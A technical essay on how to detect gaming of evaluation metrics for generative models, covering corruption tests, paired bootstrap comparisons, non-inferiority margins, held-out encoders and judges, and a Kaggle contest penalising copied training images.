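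Passing such a test is weak evidence that a metric is reliable if almost every metric can pass. *M3-Score* added increasing levels of noise to 500 brain scans and computed ten metrics. Eight ranked the noise levels perfectly, and the other two had rank correlations of 0.982. The eight included FID, PSNR and SSIM, which all have serious weaknesses elsewhere. FID, for example, gave a better score to the worse version of the Muse image generator.

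Corruptions are more informative when they target a likely weakness of a particular score. *What Makes a 3D Scene Editable?* (Patro, Mehra and Bhatia, 2026) takes this approach in EditBench3D, a benchmark for programs that edit 3D scenes from instructions such as "make the chair blue". The benchmark scores fidelity (whether the requested change happened), locality (whether other areas of the image stayed the same), consistency (whether the views agree) and preservation (whether the rest of the scene kept its appearance and shape).

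Before comparing any editing programs, Patro and colleagues took correctly edited artificial scenes, damaged them and specified how the scores should respond.

| Damage | Required response |
|---|---|
| Tint everything except the target object | Locality and preservation fall, and fidelity does not rise |
| Use mismatched textures in different views | Consistency falls |
| Make only part of the requested change | Fidelity falls |
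| Blur every view | Consistency gains no artificial advantage |

The evaluators accept a configuration of the metrics only if it meets these requirements. The blur test addresses the weakness that probably helped the *LoGo* video model. Another test adds a halo around the edited object. A thin halo hardly changes the average over a large image, so the benchmark also computes a separate score for the ring just outside the object.

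The researchers fixed the requirements in advance, so they couldn't change the expected answer after seeing the scores. But they used the same corruptions to choose the metric settings, so success on them is not independent evidence that the metrics work. The paper also doesn't tabulate the corrupted scenes' scores, so readers can't see how clearly each one passed.

### Sanity checks for fidelity and diversity metrics

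In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested 12 metrics on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Six measure fidelity, meaning how realistic the generated data are, and six measure diversity. The 12 include improved precision and recall, which many papers on image generation report.

The researchers collected known failures from earlier papers, added some of their own and turned them into 15 checks. In one, the generator gradually stops producing some of the clusters in the real data. In another, a single outlier lies far from the other points. A program applied a total of 30 pass/fail criteria to each metric. Density, the best metric, met 18, and the other 11 metrics met between 9 and 13.

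Some of these criteria are strict because they require scores near 0 or 1 in extreme cases. A metric can fail them and still rank generators correctly. But the metrics also did poorly on the 14 criteria that mostly require only broadly sensible behaviour, with none meeting more than nine.

All 12 metrics responded correctly when the average of the generated data moved away from the real average, but they all failed when the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and matched in many others. This is probably because the metrics rely on distances between points. Suppose real and generated data have 1,000 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two random points averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 89. Moving the generated data by 5 in one dimension leaves almost no overlap there, but adds only 25 to the average squared distance.

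Räisä and colleagues acknowledge that real data are more complicated than their examples and that an imperfect metric can still be useful, but argue that a metric which fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in harder ones. That is reasonable when the harder cases present the same difficulty, but a failure on outliers, for example, need not matter for data without any. They make a similar distinction in their advice, recommending the improved precision metric for detecting lost or invented clusters but advising against it when outliers are a concern.

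A metric designed to fix one failure can still have others. Other researchers had designed symmetric precision and recall to handle data on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, where many metrics give wrong results. These two metrics were the only pair to fully pass a check on such data, but both failed a basic check in which the real and generated data differed only in their spread.

### Attacks that nobody has tried

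One bad output with a good score proves that a metric has a weakness, but a metric that passes a test may still fail on outputs the evaluators didn't try. GuacaMol's novelty score detected the dummy generator that copied training molecules, but not AddCarbon, which changed them only slightly.

Franca and Tong found a similar problem when they examined a fix for generative perplexity. The fix divides perplexity by e^H_pos, where H_pos is the entropy of the tokens at each position across texts, averaged over all positions. Periodic-400's texts are identical, so its H_pos is zero and its score stays the same, while the scores of more varied generators improve.

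The repair has its own weakness. The true entropy H(G) equals L · H_pos minus the total correlation, TC, which measures how strongly the tokens at different positions depend on one another. Substituting this into the earlier formula gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{GenPPL}}{e^{H_{\text{pos}}}}=\exp\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(G\,\Vert\,R)-\mathrm{TC}}{L}\right)$$

A generator can lower the adjusted score by making parts of a text depend on each other, even if the dependence is meaningless. Mirror-5000 does this by copying the first half of each text, and it got a better adjusted score than every trained diffusion model in the comparison. Franca and Tong therefore treat H_pos mainly as a separate diagnostic.

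They advise researchers to check that any new metric ranks simple programs like these last. In their study, four of the six set-comparison measures did so on OpenWebText. A measure based on short character sequences ranked Mirror-5000 above two trained generators, and a Fréchet distance on GPT-2 features ranked both Mirror-5000 and Phrase bank above CoBit-M. CoBit-M's repetitive output may partly explain its poor results, but much of its text is at least readable.

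All four programs clearly failed on MAUVE, but Franca and Tong designed them to exploit perplexity, not MAUVE. Their failure is therefore little evidence of how MAUVE would rate a generator trained to score well on it.

A harder test is to have a program search for bad outputs that score well. Such a search found the noise pattern that lowered FID, which a person would have been unlikely to design by hand. A search that finds nothing is only limited evidence that the benchmark is hard to game, because a developer's training run may use much more computing power and find a weakness the evaluator missed.

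## Comparing methods object by object

A companion metric protects a benchmark only if evaluators can distinguish a real loss from random variation. This is difficult in 3D generation because some objects are much harder than others. A plain box is easier to rebuild from one photograph than a teapot with a thin handle, and such differences can be far larger than the difference between two methods. A paired comparison removes much of this variation. The evaluator runs both methods on the same objects, subtracts one score from the other for each object, and averages the differences.

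### Taking differences before averaging

Suppose an evaluator measures the Chamfer distance of a baseline and a new method on five objects. Lower is better.

| Object | Baseline | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

The new method is worse on every object, but an evaluator who treats the two columns as unrelated samples would miss this. The sample variances are 10 and 10.325, so the standard error of the difference between the means, which measures how much that difference typically varies by chance, is √((10 + 10.325)/5), or about 2.0. A loss of 0.5 is small enough by comparison to look like chance variation.

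The variance of a difference also depends on the covariance of the two scores:

$$\mathrm{var}(A-B)=\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$$

Here the covariance is high, at 10.15, because both methods do badly on the same objects. The variance of the differences is 10 + 10.325 − 20.3 = 0.025, so the standard error is √(0.025/5), or about 0.07, and the loss is seven times that. An unpaired comparison would need about 4,000 objects per method to be as precise. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true loss, runs from 0.30 to 0.70 with pairing and from −4.1 to 5.1 without it.

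Real benchmarks gain less from pairing than this example, where the two columns have a correlation of 0.999. If two methods' scores have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 29%. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) measured how much altering images changes the accuracy of vision models. Pairing cut the standard error by about 40% for digital distortions but by less than 10% for the most severe alterations.

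Pairing requires no extra runs if both methods have already run on the same objects, but readers can't do it from two published averages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends that papers report the average difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two sets of scores. Publishing the score for every object would also let later researchers pair their own methods with older ones.

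### Limiting the loss in advance

A precise estimate of a loss does not settle whether the loss is acceptable. Medical researchers face the same problem when a cheaper treatment may be slightly less effective than the usual one. They fix a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will accept, before they see the results. A benchmark can use such margins as a guard against metric gaming by accepting a new method only if, on the same objects:

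- the whole confidence interval for its gain on the custom score is above zero, and
- for every companion metric, the whole confidence interval for its loss is below that metric's margin.

In the five-object example, the interval for the loss in Chamfer distance runs from 0.30 to 0.70, so the result depends on the margin.

| Margin | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | The method passes, because even the upper end is below the margin |
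| 0.5 | The method does not pass, because the loss may be above or below the margin |
| 0.2 | The method fails clearly, because even the lower end is above the margin |

Without pairing, the interval reaches 5.1, so the method passes at none of these margins. An evaluator who checked only for a statistically significant loss would have passed it, because the unpaired interval includes zero. The guard thus removes an incentive to run small or imprecise tests. Unlike a fixed minimum score, it also measures the loss against a baseline and allows for chance.

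A method must pass on every companion metric, so adding metrics does not make the guard more likely to accept a bad method. But each added metric increases the chance that a good method fails by bad luck, so the benchmark needs enough objects to keep that chance low. If the per-object differences on a metric have a standard deviation of 2 and the margin is 0.5, a method with no true loss needs about 126 objects for an 80% chance of passing on that metric.

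Developers who set the margin after seeing the results could pick one that gives the verdict they want. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which tests whether language models stay accurate when another model challenges their answers, fixed a margin of 5 percentage points before running the remaining tests. The trained model passed because the interval for its change in accuracy ran from −1.5 to +6.1 points. The base model failed because its interval ran from −28.8 to −13.5. Any margin between 1.5 and 28.8 points would have given the same verdicts, which makes the result more convincing than if it had depended on choosing 5.

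The margin should depend on how much a loss would matter to users, but researchers often set it for other reasons. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 percentage points because its test could not detect a smaller difference, and advises a tighter margin where errors would do serious harm.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained image generators that partly grade their own pictures and compared them with a version in which an outside model graded every picture. They used a rule from medical trials to set a margin, the largest loss in score they would allow. The margin was half the benefit of outside grading, or twice the standard error of the untuned generator's score if that was larger. For the generator Show-o2, this allowed a loss of 3.7 points on GenEval and 1.9 on DPG-Bench, two tests of how well images follow prompts.

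This rule is more lenient than it seems, because Chen and Pan overstated the benefit by measuring it against a generator that had graded only itself and got worse as a result. On DPG-Bench, outside grading raised Show-o2 from 85.0 to 85.9, but a method could in principle pass with a true score just above 84.0, which is lower than the untuned generator's. In practice, every method that passed also beat the untuned generator.

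Small permitted losses can also add up. If each new method may be 0.5 worse than the previous winner, then after ten rounds the winner could be 5 worse than the method they started from. Comparing every method with one fixed baseline prevents this.

*CrownGen* (Bae, Son and colleagues, 2025) applied a non-inferiority test to generated 3D objects. Technicians designed dental crowns for 26 cases twice, once by hand and once starting from a generated shape. Two dentists rated each crown from 1 to 3 on four criteria, and the researchers fixed the non-inferiority margin at 0.10 points in advance. The average rating was 2.938 with the generator and 2.928 without it. The interval for the difference stayed within the margin but included zero, so the crowns designed from generated shapes were non-inferior but not shown to be better. Starting from a generated shape also cut the average design time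 from 900 to 740 seconds.

The rating scale weakens this result. About 95% of the ratings in both groups were the maximum, 3, and on one criterion the difference was zero in every case. Two crowns could differ noticeably and both get a 3. An insensitive companion metric makes any non-inferiority test easier to pass, so evaluators should check that the metric detects known damage before they set its non-inferiority margin.

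### Resampling whole objects

The interval in the five-object example came from a formula for averages. Evaluators can use the bootstrap for averages and also for statistics with no simple formula, such as a correlation or a ratio. A paired bootstrap has four steps:

1. Draw objects at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some objects appear several times and others not at all.
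2. Keep both methods' scores for every object drawn, and compute the difference between the methods.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* that two methods tested on the same draw "share most of their luck", since an easy set of images helps both. In the five-object example, one draw might contain objects 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, with an average difference of 0.46. Across all possible draws, the middle 95% of average differences runs from 0.38 to 0.62. This is narrower than the formula's interval of 0.30 to 0.70, because the bootstrap understates uncertainty when there are very few objects.

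The program must use the same draw of objects for both methods. If it draws separately for each method, the standard error in the example rises from about 0.06 to 1.8. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, report this mistake in their own software, which checked safety benchmarks for language models by comparing scores before and after rewording the questions. In one case, the separate draws gave a ratio of about 9.5 with an interval 26.4 wide.

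Li and colleagues did not repeat that case with correct pairing, so the figure does not show how much of the width came from the mistake. Their argument about the mechanism is still sound, and readers can't detect the error from the published numbers. Li and colleagues now require the program to draw each question together with all its reworded versions. Broken pairing is most dangerous when evaluators look only for a significant loss, because the wider interval makes a real loss look like chance. Under the non-inferiority guard, the wider interval would usually make a method fail instead.

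Evaluators should resample by object, even when each object yields many scores. *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, June 2026) tests whether simple geometric checks, such as whether a mesh is watertight, agree with a vision-language model that compares rendered objects. For each of 60 scanned objects, the study used a mesh from each of two generators and a damaged copy of each mesh. These four meshes form six pairs, which are not independent because each mesh appears in three of them.

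The geometric checks agreed with the judge in 62% of the usable pairs. Treating all 262 pairs as independent gave an interval of 56% to 68%, while resampling the 60 objects gave 55% to 69%. The difference was small here, but on a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

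The same applies to random seeds. A generator can make a good chair with one seed and a bad one with another, so evaluators often generate each object several times. They should average the seeds for each object before taking the difference. If the true difference between two methods varies across objects with variance V, and the random seeds add variance W, then n objects with K seeds each give

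$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{V+W/K}{n}}$$

With V = 1, W = 4 and 100 objects, the standard error is 0.22 with one seed per object and 0.14 with four. Using 400 objects with one seed each takes the same number of outputs as the four-seed design and lowers the standard error to 0.11, so extra objects, if available, help more than extra seeds.

*Images Talk Back* (2026), which proposes a way to steer image generators, used six seeds for each of GenEval's 553 prompts and scored all 3,318 images. The methods it compared started from the same random noise, which can make the scores of related generators more strongly correlated. But the same seed does not guarantee the same image. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) generated images alone and then in a batch, with the same prompt and seed. The two versions had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.96 to 0.98 for one diffusion model, but as low as 0.229 for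 another kind of generator. Evaluators should therefore use the same batch size and hardware for both methods. Comparing methods prompt by prompt still works without identical noise, though it may be less precise.

Resampling objects does not account for chance in training, since training the same method again may produce a better or worse generator. Chen and Pan therefore trained each version with five seeds and computed their intervals from the differences between matching runs.

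When many methods are compared, some differences will also look significant by chance. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with Holm's procedure, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. They were comparing programs that score image captions. On one test set, they found significant differences in almost none of the 28 pairs among the eight best programs, so it gave little basis for ranking those eight.

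### Counting wins and failures

An average doesn't show how often one method beats another. Suppose a new method is tested on 100 objects, and it lowers the Chamfer distance by 0.1 on 90 of them and raises it by 5 on the other 10. It wins on 90% of objects, but its average is worse by 0.41. Evaluators can report the share of objects won alongside the average difference, counting each tie as half a win. A user who can inspect and reject bad outputs might prefer this method, but someone who needs every object to be usable would not.

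Both counts must include failed outputs. Suppose the new method in the five-object example had produced no usable mesh for object 5. Its average over the other four would be 5.45, which looks better than the baseline's 6.0 over all five. Comparing only the four shared objects puts the baseline ahead, with an average of 5.0, but still leaves out the failure.

This problem affects published scores for programs that reconstruct computer-aided design (CAD) models. *CADFather* (2026) points out that an earlier comparison scored only valid outputs, so each program's average covered a different set of parts. CAD-Recode, for example, had failed on 27.9% of the parts. *MIRAGE-CAD* (2026) compares two programs' shape accuracy only on parts where both outputs can be scored. It tests their rates of valid output separately, so readers can see how often each program failed.

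Evaluators can also give each failure a fixed bad score. *SurvICL* (2026), a study of programs that predict the time until an event, gave failed runs a score that is trivial to achieve, so that every comparison covered all 63 datasets. For 3D objects, the equivalent might be the score of a plain sphere. The average loss depends on the penalty chosen. In the example, it is 2.36 if the failure on object 5 counts as a distance of 20, and a harsher penalty would raise it. The share of objects won stays the same as long as the penalty is worse than the baseline's score. Because the penalty can change the average, it should be part of the benchmark's published rules, along with the failure rate.

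Discarding uncertain judgements has a similar effect. Asaria and colleagues showed each pair of meshes to the judge in both orders and dropped the pair if the verdict changed, which happened about 26% of the time. They kept 83% of the pairs that compared a mesh with its own damaged copy, but only 66% of those that compared different generators and included a damaged mesh. The geometric checks agreed with the judge on only 53% of the pairs kept in this second group, so the overall agreement of 62% may overstate agreement across the full set. Counting a changed verdict as a tie would have kept the dropped pairs in the result.

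### What to do about FID

FID can't be calculated for a single image, because it compares whole sets of images and one image has no covariance. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) traces some apparently contradictory findings to researchers who read the distance as a measure of individual image quality.

Evaluators can still pair the sets. *Q-Drift* (2026), which proposes a correction for image generators that store numbers at reduced precision, matched each corrected image with its uncorrected counterpart. It then drew matched pairs at random, computed FID with and without the correction against the same resampled set of reference images, and took the difference, repeating this 1,000 times. The interval for the difference showed a clear improvement in six of seven settings but included zero in the seventh, which had the smallest gain.

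When a bootstrap resample is the same size as the original sample, duplicates leave only about 63% of its images distinct, and FID tends to rise as the number of distinct images falls. In *Bernoulli Flow Models* (2026), a generator of bedroom pictures had an FID of 5.86 on the full sample, but its bootstrap interval, 6.03 to 6.22, lay entirely above that value. The difference from a rival generator was 0.35 on the full samples and averaged 0.34 in the bootstrap, so the bias mostly cancelled, though *Q-Drift* warns that pairing does not guarantee this. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a study of combined diffusion models, used resamples of 15,823 images, about 10,000 of them distinct, to match an FID computed on 10,000 images.

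Kernel inception distance (KID) also compares sets of features, but its expected value does not depend on the number of images, so it avoids part of the problem. If a generator makes many views of each object, evaluators can instead compute a Fréchet distance for each object, as MVGBench does, and pair those values across methods.

### Eight video models on the same 100 examples

*RIGIDBENCH* (Jain and Wu, August 2026) used paired comparisons to test video models on the motion of solid objects. Jain and Wu simulated everyday objects falling, bouncing, rolling and colliding. Each model received the first frame and a short description of the motion, then generated the rest of the video. All eight models ran on the same 100 examples, and the benchmark reports ten separate measurements with no overall score.

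Three of the ten appear below. Trajectory error is the typical distance between an object's position in the generated video and in the simulation, divided by the average distance objects moved from start to finish. Identity error measures how much an object's appearance differs from the reference. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Trajectory error | SSIM | Identity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 Fast | 1.98 | 0.722 | 0.444 |
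| Seedance 2.0 | 2.02 | 0.735 | 0.445 |
| Grok Imagine | 2.30 | 0.901 | 0.459 |
| Veo 3.1 | 2.47 | 0.879 | 0.516 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 2.63 | 0.902 | 0.517 |
| Wan 2.2 | 2.64 | 0.925 | 0.501 |
| Kling 3.0 | 2.76 | 0.912 | 0.553 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 2.84 | 0.909 | 0.484 |

SSIM and trajectory accuracy rank the models in nearly opposite orders. Their correlation across the eight averages is −0.89, with an interval from −0.99 to −0.43. The paired results show that a few unusual videos did not cause this. Seedance 2.0 Fast had a lower trajectory error than each non-Seedance model on at least 65% of the examples, but a lower SSIM than each of them on at least 91%. A benchmark that reported only SSIM would have ranked the two models with the most accurate trajectories last.

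The correlation depends heavily on the two Seedance models, which come from the same family. The published averages of the other six models give a correlation of about −0.49, but six models are too few to distinguish that from zero. The results are good evidence that SSIM misjudges the Seedance models' motion, but weaker evidence that SSIM and accurate motion conflict in general. A small shift of the whole picture or a change in colour can lower SSIM considerably while barely affecting an object's path.

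Jain and Wu also trained Wan 2.2 further on 5,000 simulated videos and compared it with the original on the same 100 examples.

| Measurement | Average change | 95% interval | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory error | −0.53 | −0.86 to −0.25 | Better |
| SSIM | +0.0021 | 0.0000 to +0.0044 | Slightly better |
| LPIPS | +0.0020 | −0.0001 to +0.0040 | Unclear |
| Identity error | +0.022 | +0.001 to +0.045 | Worse |

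The training reduced trajectory error by about 20%, but the paired comparison showed a small loss that SSIM did not. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on the margin, which the researchers had not set in advance. The new version would pass a benchmark that allowed identity error to increase by up to 0.05, but would fail if the limit were 0.03.

The 20% drop in trajectory error is probably somewhat overstated. Jain and Wu saved six versions during training and chose the one with the lowest trajectory error on the same 100 examples used for the final comparison. The direction of the change is more certain, because all six versions had a lower trajectory error than the original. They also all had a higher identity error. A lighter form of training, which adjusts a small set of added weights, cut trajectory error by 0.33. Its results were not clearly different from those of full training,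 as the interval for the difference included zero.

The ten measurements also treat failures differently. If an object vanishes from a generated video, the frames without it lower the score for overlap with the reference, but the program leaves those frames out of two other scores, the distance between the objects' centres and the Chamfer distance between their outlines. A model that makes a badly placed object disappear could therefore avoid a penalty on these two scores. Reporting the overlap score beside them makes this easier to detect.

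### Precise results from a poor metric

Pairing reduces noise but leaves a metric's bias unchanged. If a metric gives blurrier images better scores, it will do so for almost every object, and the paired interval will be narrow around the wrong answer. For example, when researchers altered pictures before compression to improve their LPIPS, the altered versions usually scored better on LPIPS but people usually didn't prefer them, so testing more pairs would have made the wrong result look more certain.

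Evaluators need separate evidence that a metric measures what they want. Jain and Wu moved simulated objects by known distances and found that their trajectory error rose equally for sideways movement and movement along the camera's line of sight. A two-dimensional measure missed the movement along the line of sight. They also swapped one object's appearance for another's. Identity error was 6.3 times as sensitive to the swap as to a change in brightness, compared with 1.3 times for a plain comparison of pixels.

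These checks support the two measurements, but the benchmark has only one simulated continuation for each first frame. The frame and description do not specify every physical property, such as how bouncy a ball is, so a video in which the ball bounces differently but plausibly counts as an error, no matter how many examples the evaluator pairs.

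## Checks against scores and data the method never saw

Evaluators can often detect metric gaming with held-out checks, which use data, an encoder, a scoring model or a judge that played no part in training a method, tuning it or choosing its final version. A real improvement in the method should usually improve its results on these checks too, but there is no reason to expect this if the method has only exploited a quirk of its training score.

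### What each check can catch

| Held out | What the check can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test objects or prompts | Tuning to particular test items | Flaws in the metric, which affect new objects as well |
| Real images | Copies of the training images | Distortions that the metric does not penalise |
| Encoder | Outputs that exploit one encoder's weaknesses | Copied images, and weaknesses that both encoders share |
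| Scoring model | Outputs that exploit one model's errors | Errors that both models make |
| Human judges | Visible faults that automatic scores overlook | Copied images, lack of variety and properties that people cannot see |

An early text-to-3D system illustrates why changing the test images is not enough. *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system makes 3D objects from captions without any 3D training data. For each caption, it trains a small network that stores the colour and density of every point in space. Over thousands of steps, it renders the object from random directions and adjusts the network to raise the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the caption. Without further constraints, this produced semi-transparent floating fragments that had high CLIP similarity to the caption but looked wrong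 to people.

The researchers therefore held out a camera position and an encoder for testing. They rendered the test pictures from 45 degrees above the object instead of 30, and scored them with the held-out encoder. Their measure, R-Precision, is the percentage of pictures for which the scoring model picks out the caption used to make the object. They compared two versions of CLIP, B/32 and B/16, and LiT, a similar pair of encoders trained on other data.

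| Objects optimised for | Scored by CLIP B/32 | Scored by CLIP B/16 | Scored by LiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 86.6 | 74.2 | 42.8 |
| CLIP B/16 | 59.8 | 93.5 | 35.6 |
| LiT | 59.5 | 66.7 | 88.9 |
| None (real photographs) | 77.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |

All generated objects were scored from the new camera position, but those optimised for a given encoder still scored higher on it than real photographs did. Scoring them with a different encoder exposed this overfitting, which the change of camera had not revealed.

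The held-out scores were still an imperfect guide to quality. Objects optimised for CLIP B/32 scored best, but Jain and colleagues found them too smooth and simple and thought LiT gave the most detailed shapes and textures. The test captions were also not fully held out, because the researchers had tuned their settings by eye on 20 to 74 of the 153.

### Three encoders left out of training

In September 2026, Zhang, Shi and colleagues applied the same principle to image generators in *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*. They trained on features from SigLIP2, Inception and MAE, and held out ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP. While FD-loss matches one mean and one covariance for all the images, their method, MGFlow, also divides the features into as many as 16 groups and matches the mean and covariance of each.

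The table compares FD-loss, AdvFD and the better version of MGFlow. All three used the encoders SigLIP2, Inception and MAE in training. The held-out score is the average FDr over the other three encoders, so real validation photographs would score 1.

| Generator | FID: FD-loss | FID: AdvFD | FID: MGFlow | Held-out: FD-loss | Held-out: AdvFD | Held-out: MGFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.28 | 8.45 | 6.03 | 5.70 |
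| JiT-L | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 5.46 | 3.20 | 2.96 |
| JiT-H | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 4.44 | 2.93 | 2.57 |
| pMF-B | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.56 | 4.49 | 4.22 | 3.76 |
| pMF-L | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 2.72 | 2.57 | 2.24 |
| pMF-H | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.07 | 2.69 | 2.50 | 1.88 |

For every generator, MGFlow has the worst FID of the three methods and the best held-out score. This may be partly because FD-loss and AdvFD minimise the quantity that FID measures, while this version of MGFlow minimises a KL divergence.

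MGFlow and FD-loss score almost the same on the three encoders used for training. For pMF-H, the average FDr over those encoders fell from 7.65 before training to 1.09 with FD-loss and 1.02 with MGFlow. Over the held-out encoders, it fell from 6.09 to 2.69 with FD-loss and 1.88 with MGFlow. Both methods improved the generator on encoders they had not trained on, but by less than on the training encoders.

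Most of MGFlow's advantage over FD-loss comes from one encoder, CLIP. For pMF-H, MGFlow's CLIP ratio is 3.35, against 5.77 for FD-loss. The two methods are close on DINOv2 (1.61 against 1.74), and MGFlow is slightly worse on ConvNeXt (0.68 against 0.57). With only three held-out encoders, one large ratio can largely determine the average.

The three encoders were also not completely held out. MGFlow needs a constant to stabilise its calculations, and Zhang and colleagues tried eight to ten values for each training encoder. They chose the values with the lowest six-encoder average, which includes ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. The best value improved that average by 4% to 12% over the worst. MGFlow's held-out scores are 16% to 46% better than FD-loss's, so this choice probably explains only a small part of the difference.

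Retuning alone improved ordinary FD-loss's six-encoder average on pMF-B from 3.50 to 3.17, close to MGFlow's 3.09. A held-out check can therefore confirm that a generator is better without identifying which change made it better.

The paper's text-to-image experiment was much less strict. The training images included 53,357 pictures that were made from GenEval's own 553 prompts and had passed GenEval's test. The trained generator scored 0.900 on GenEval, up from 0.794 for the model it started from. For the remaining training images, the researchers kept the three with the highest PickScore out of every 24 candidates, and PickScore was the paper's other measure of success. Neither score was therefore a held-out check, although the PickScore test used different prompts. Comparisons with two earlier methods are fairer because those methods used training images selected in the same way.

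### A second judge for 3D meshes

Evaluators can hold out a vision-language model in the same way. Asaria and colleagues wanted a score that took little compute and predicted which of two meshes such a model would prefer. Their formula combined four geometric checks with a CLIP similarity. They fitted it to Qwen2.5-VL's verdicts and tested it against InternVL3's verdicts on objects left out of the fitting.

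It agreed with InternVL3 on 52% of 98 pairs, about the rate expected from guessing and far below the researchers' target of 75%. It had put almost all its weight on one check, which tested whether the faces of the mesh join up as they would on a real surface.

The change of judge probably did not cause this failure. The two models agreed on 83% of the 120 pairs that both judged, so a formula that copied Qwen2.5-VL perfectly would have agreed with InternVL3 about 83% of the time on similar pairs. A purely geometric score, fitted to neither model, also reached only 52% on the same 98 pairs. The measurements seem to contain too little information about quality.

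Some of the agreement between the judges would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p-c}{1-c}=\frac{0.83-0.51}{1-0.51}\approx 0.65$$

The paper reports an agreement score of 0.66 between the two models, which is usually described as substantial. But two models can agree and both be wrong. For one group of pairs, the researchers removed faces from one generator's meshes and compared each damaged mesh with the original. InternVL3 preferred the undamaged mesh in only 40% of 50 pairs, which is no better than guessing. Yet the two models agreed on 82% of the pairs in this group that both had judged. The damage may have been hard to see in the rendered pictures, in which case both models were probably responding to the same irrelevant details. Asaria and colleagues did not compare either model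 with human raters.

### A contest with a hidden encoder

Copying is a different problem, because a copied photograph looks realistic to any person and scores as realistic with any encoder. Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, describe a contest they designed with copying in mind and ran on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Participants received 20,579 ImageNet photographs of dogs and wrote programs to generate 10,000 new ones, each 64 pixels square. Over two months, 924 teams made 11,192 submissions. The top five teams won $2,000 each.

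Programs ran for at most nine hours on one graphics processor and had no internet access, so teams could not download more dog images or use networks trained elsewhere. Teams saw a public score for each submission, but the final ranking depended on a private score, whose details the organisers kept secret during the contest. Each team chose two submissions, and the better of their private scores counted.

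| | Public score | Private score |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Inception-v3 | NASNet |
| Real photographs | The training photographs | The training photographs and other photographs of dogs |

Both scores used a version of FID with a penalty for copying, called the memorization-informed Fréchet inception distance (MiFID). For each generated image, the program finds the most similar training photograph, using the cosine of the angle between their features, and subtracts that similarity from 1. The average of the results is the memorisation distance, s. With S_g for the features of the generated images and S_t for those of the training photographs:

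$$s=\frac{1}{|S_g|}\sum_{x\in S_g}\min_{y\in S_t}\left(1-\frac{|\langle x,y\rangle|}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}\right)$$

A small s means that the generated images are very close to training photographs. If s is below a threshold τ, the program divides FID by s, which makes it worse:

$$\mathrm{MiFID}=m\cdot\mathrm{FID},\qquad m=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{s+\epsilon} & \text{if } s<\tau\\[4pt] 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

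The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose τ is 0.2 and a submission has an FID of 20. If its distance s is 0.25, its MiFID is also 20, but if s is 0.1, its MiFID is about 200. A submission whose distance is just above τ gets no penalty, so a team that knew τ could aim for that.

The organisers prevented this by setting τ after the contest closed. They roughly sorted some of the submissions into copied and legitimate ones, then looked for the encoder and threshold that best separated the two groups. On this basis they chose NASNet, whose memorisation distances covered about twice as wide a range as Inception's.

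Setting the threshold afterwards could have been unfair to honest teams, so participants could appeal against a penalty. Experts also read the code of the 1,000 best submissions. The automatic penalty caught most of the lower-ranked copies and cut the reviewing work to about a fifth. The reviewers found several methods of copying:

- Some programs cropped, distorted or blended the training photographs, or added noise to them.
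- Some passed the photographs through an autoencoder, which altered them slightly and could help them escape the penalty.
- Some trained a network to turn each of a list of codes into one particular training photograph.
- Memorisation GANs looked like ordinary GANs, but the discriminator learned only to recognise the training photographs, and the generator then learned to reproduce them.

Copied submissions had some of the best plain FIDs with both encoders. Neither NASNet nor the extra photographs exposed them, which is expected if copies score as realistic with every encoder. Memorisation GANs did so well that participants argued at length over whether to allow them, and the organisers eventually banned them. Reviewers needed the code because whether such a program counts as cheating depends on how it makes its images.

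Bai and colleagues suspect that legitimate submissions memorised training photographs too. Among 500 of these submissions, FID and memorisation distance had a correlation above 0.95, so programs with better FIDs tended to make images closer to the training photographs. This is weak evidence of copying, because a program that learns to draw better dogs will also produce images more like real photographs, including the ones it trained on. A stronger test would compare the images' distance to the training photographs with their distance to new ones, since only a program that copies should make images much closer to its training photographs.

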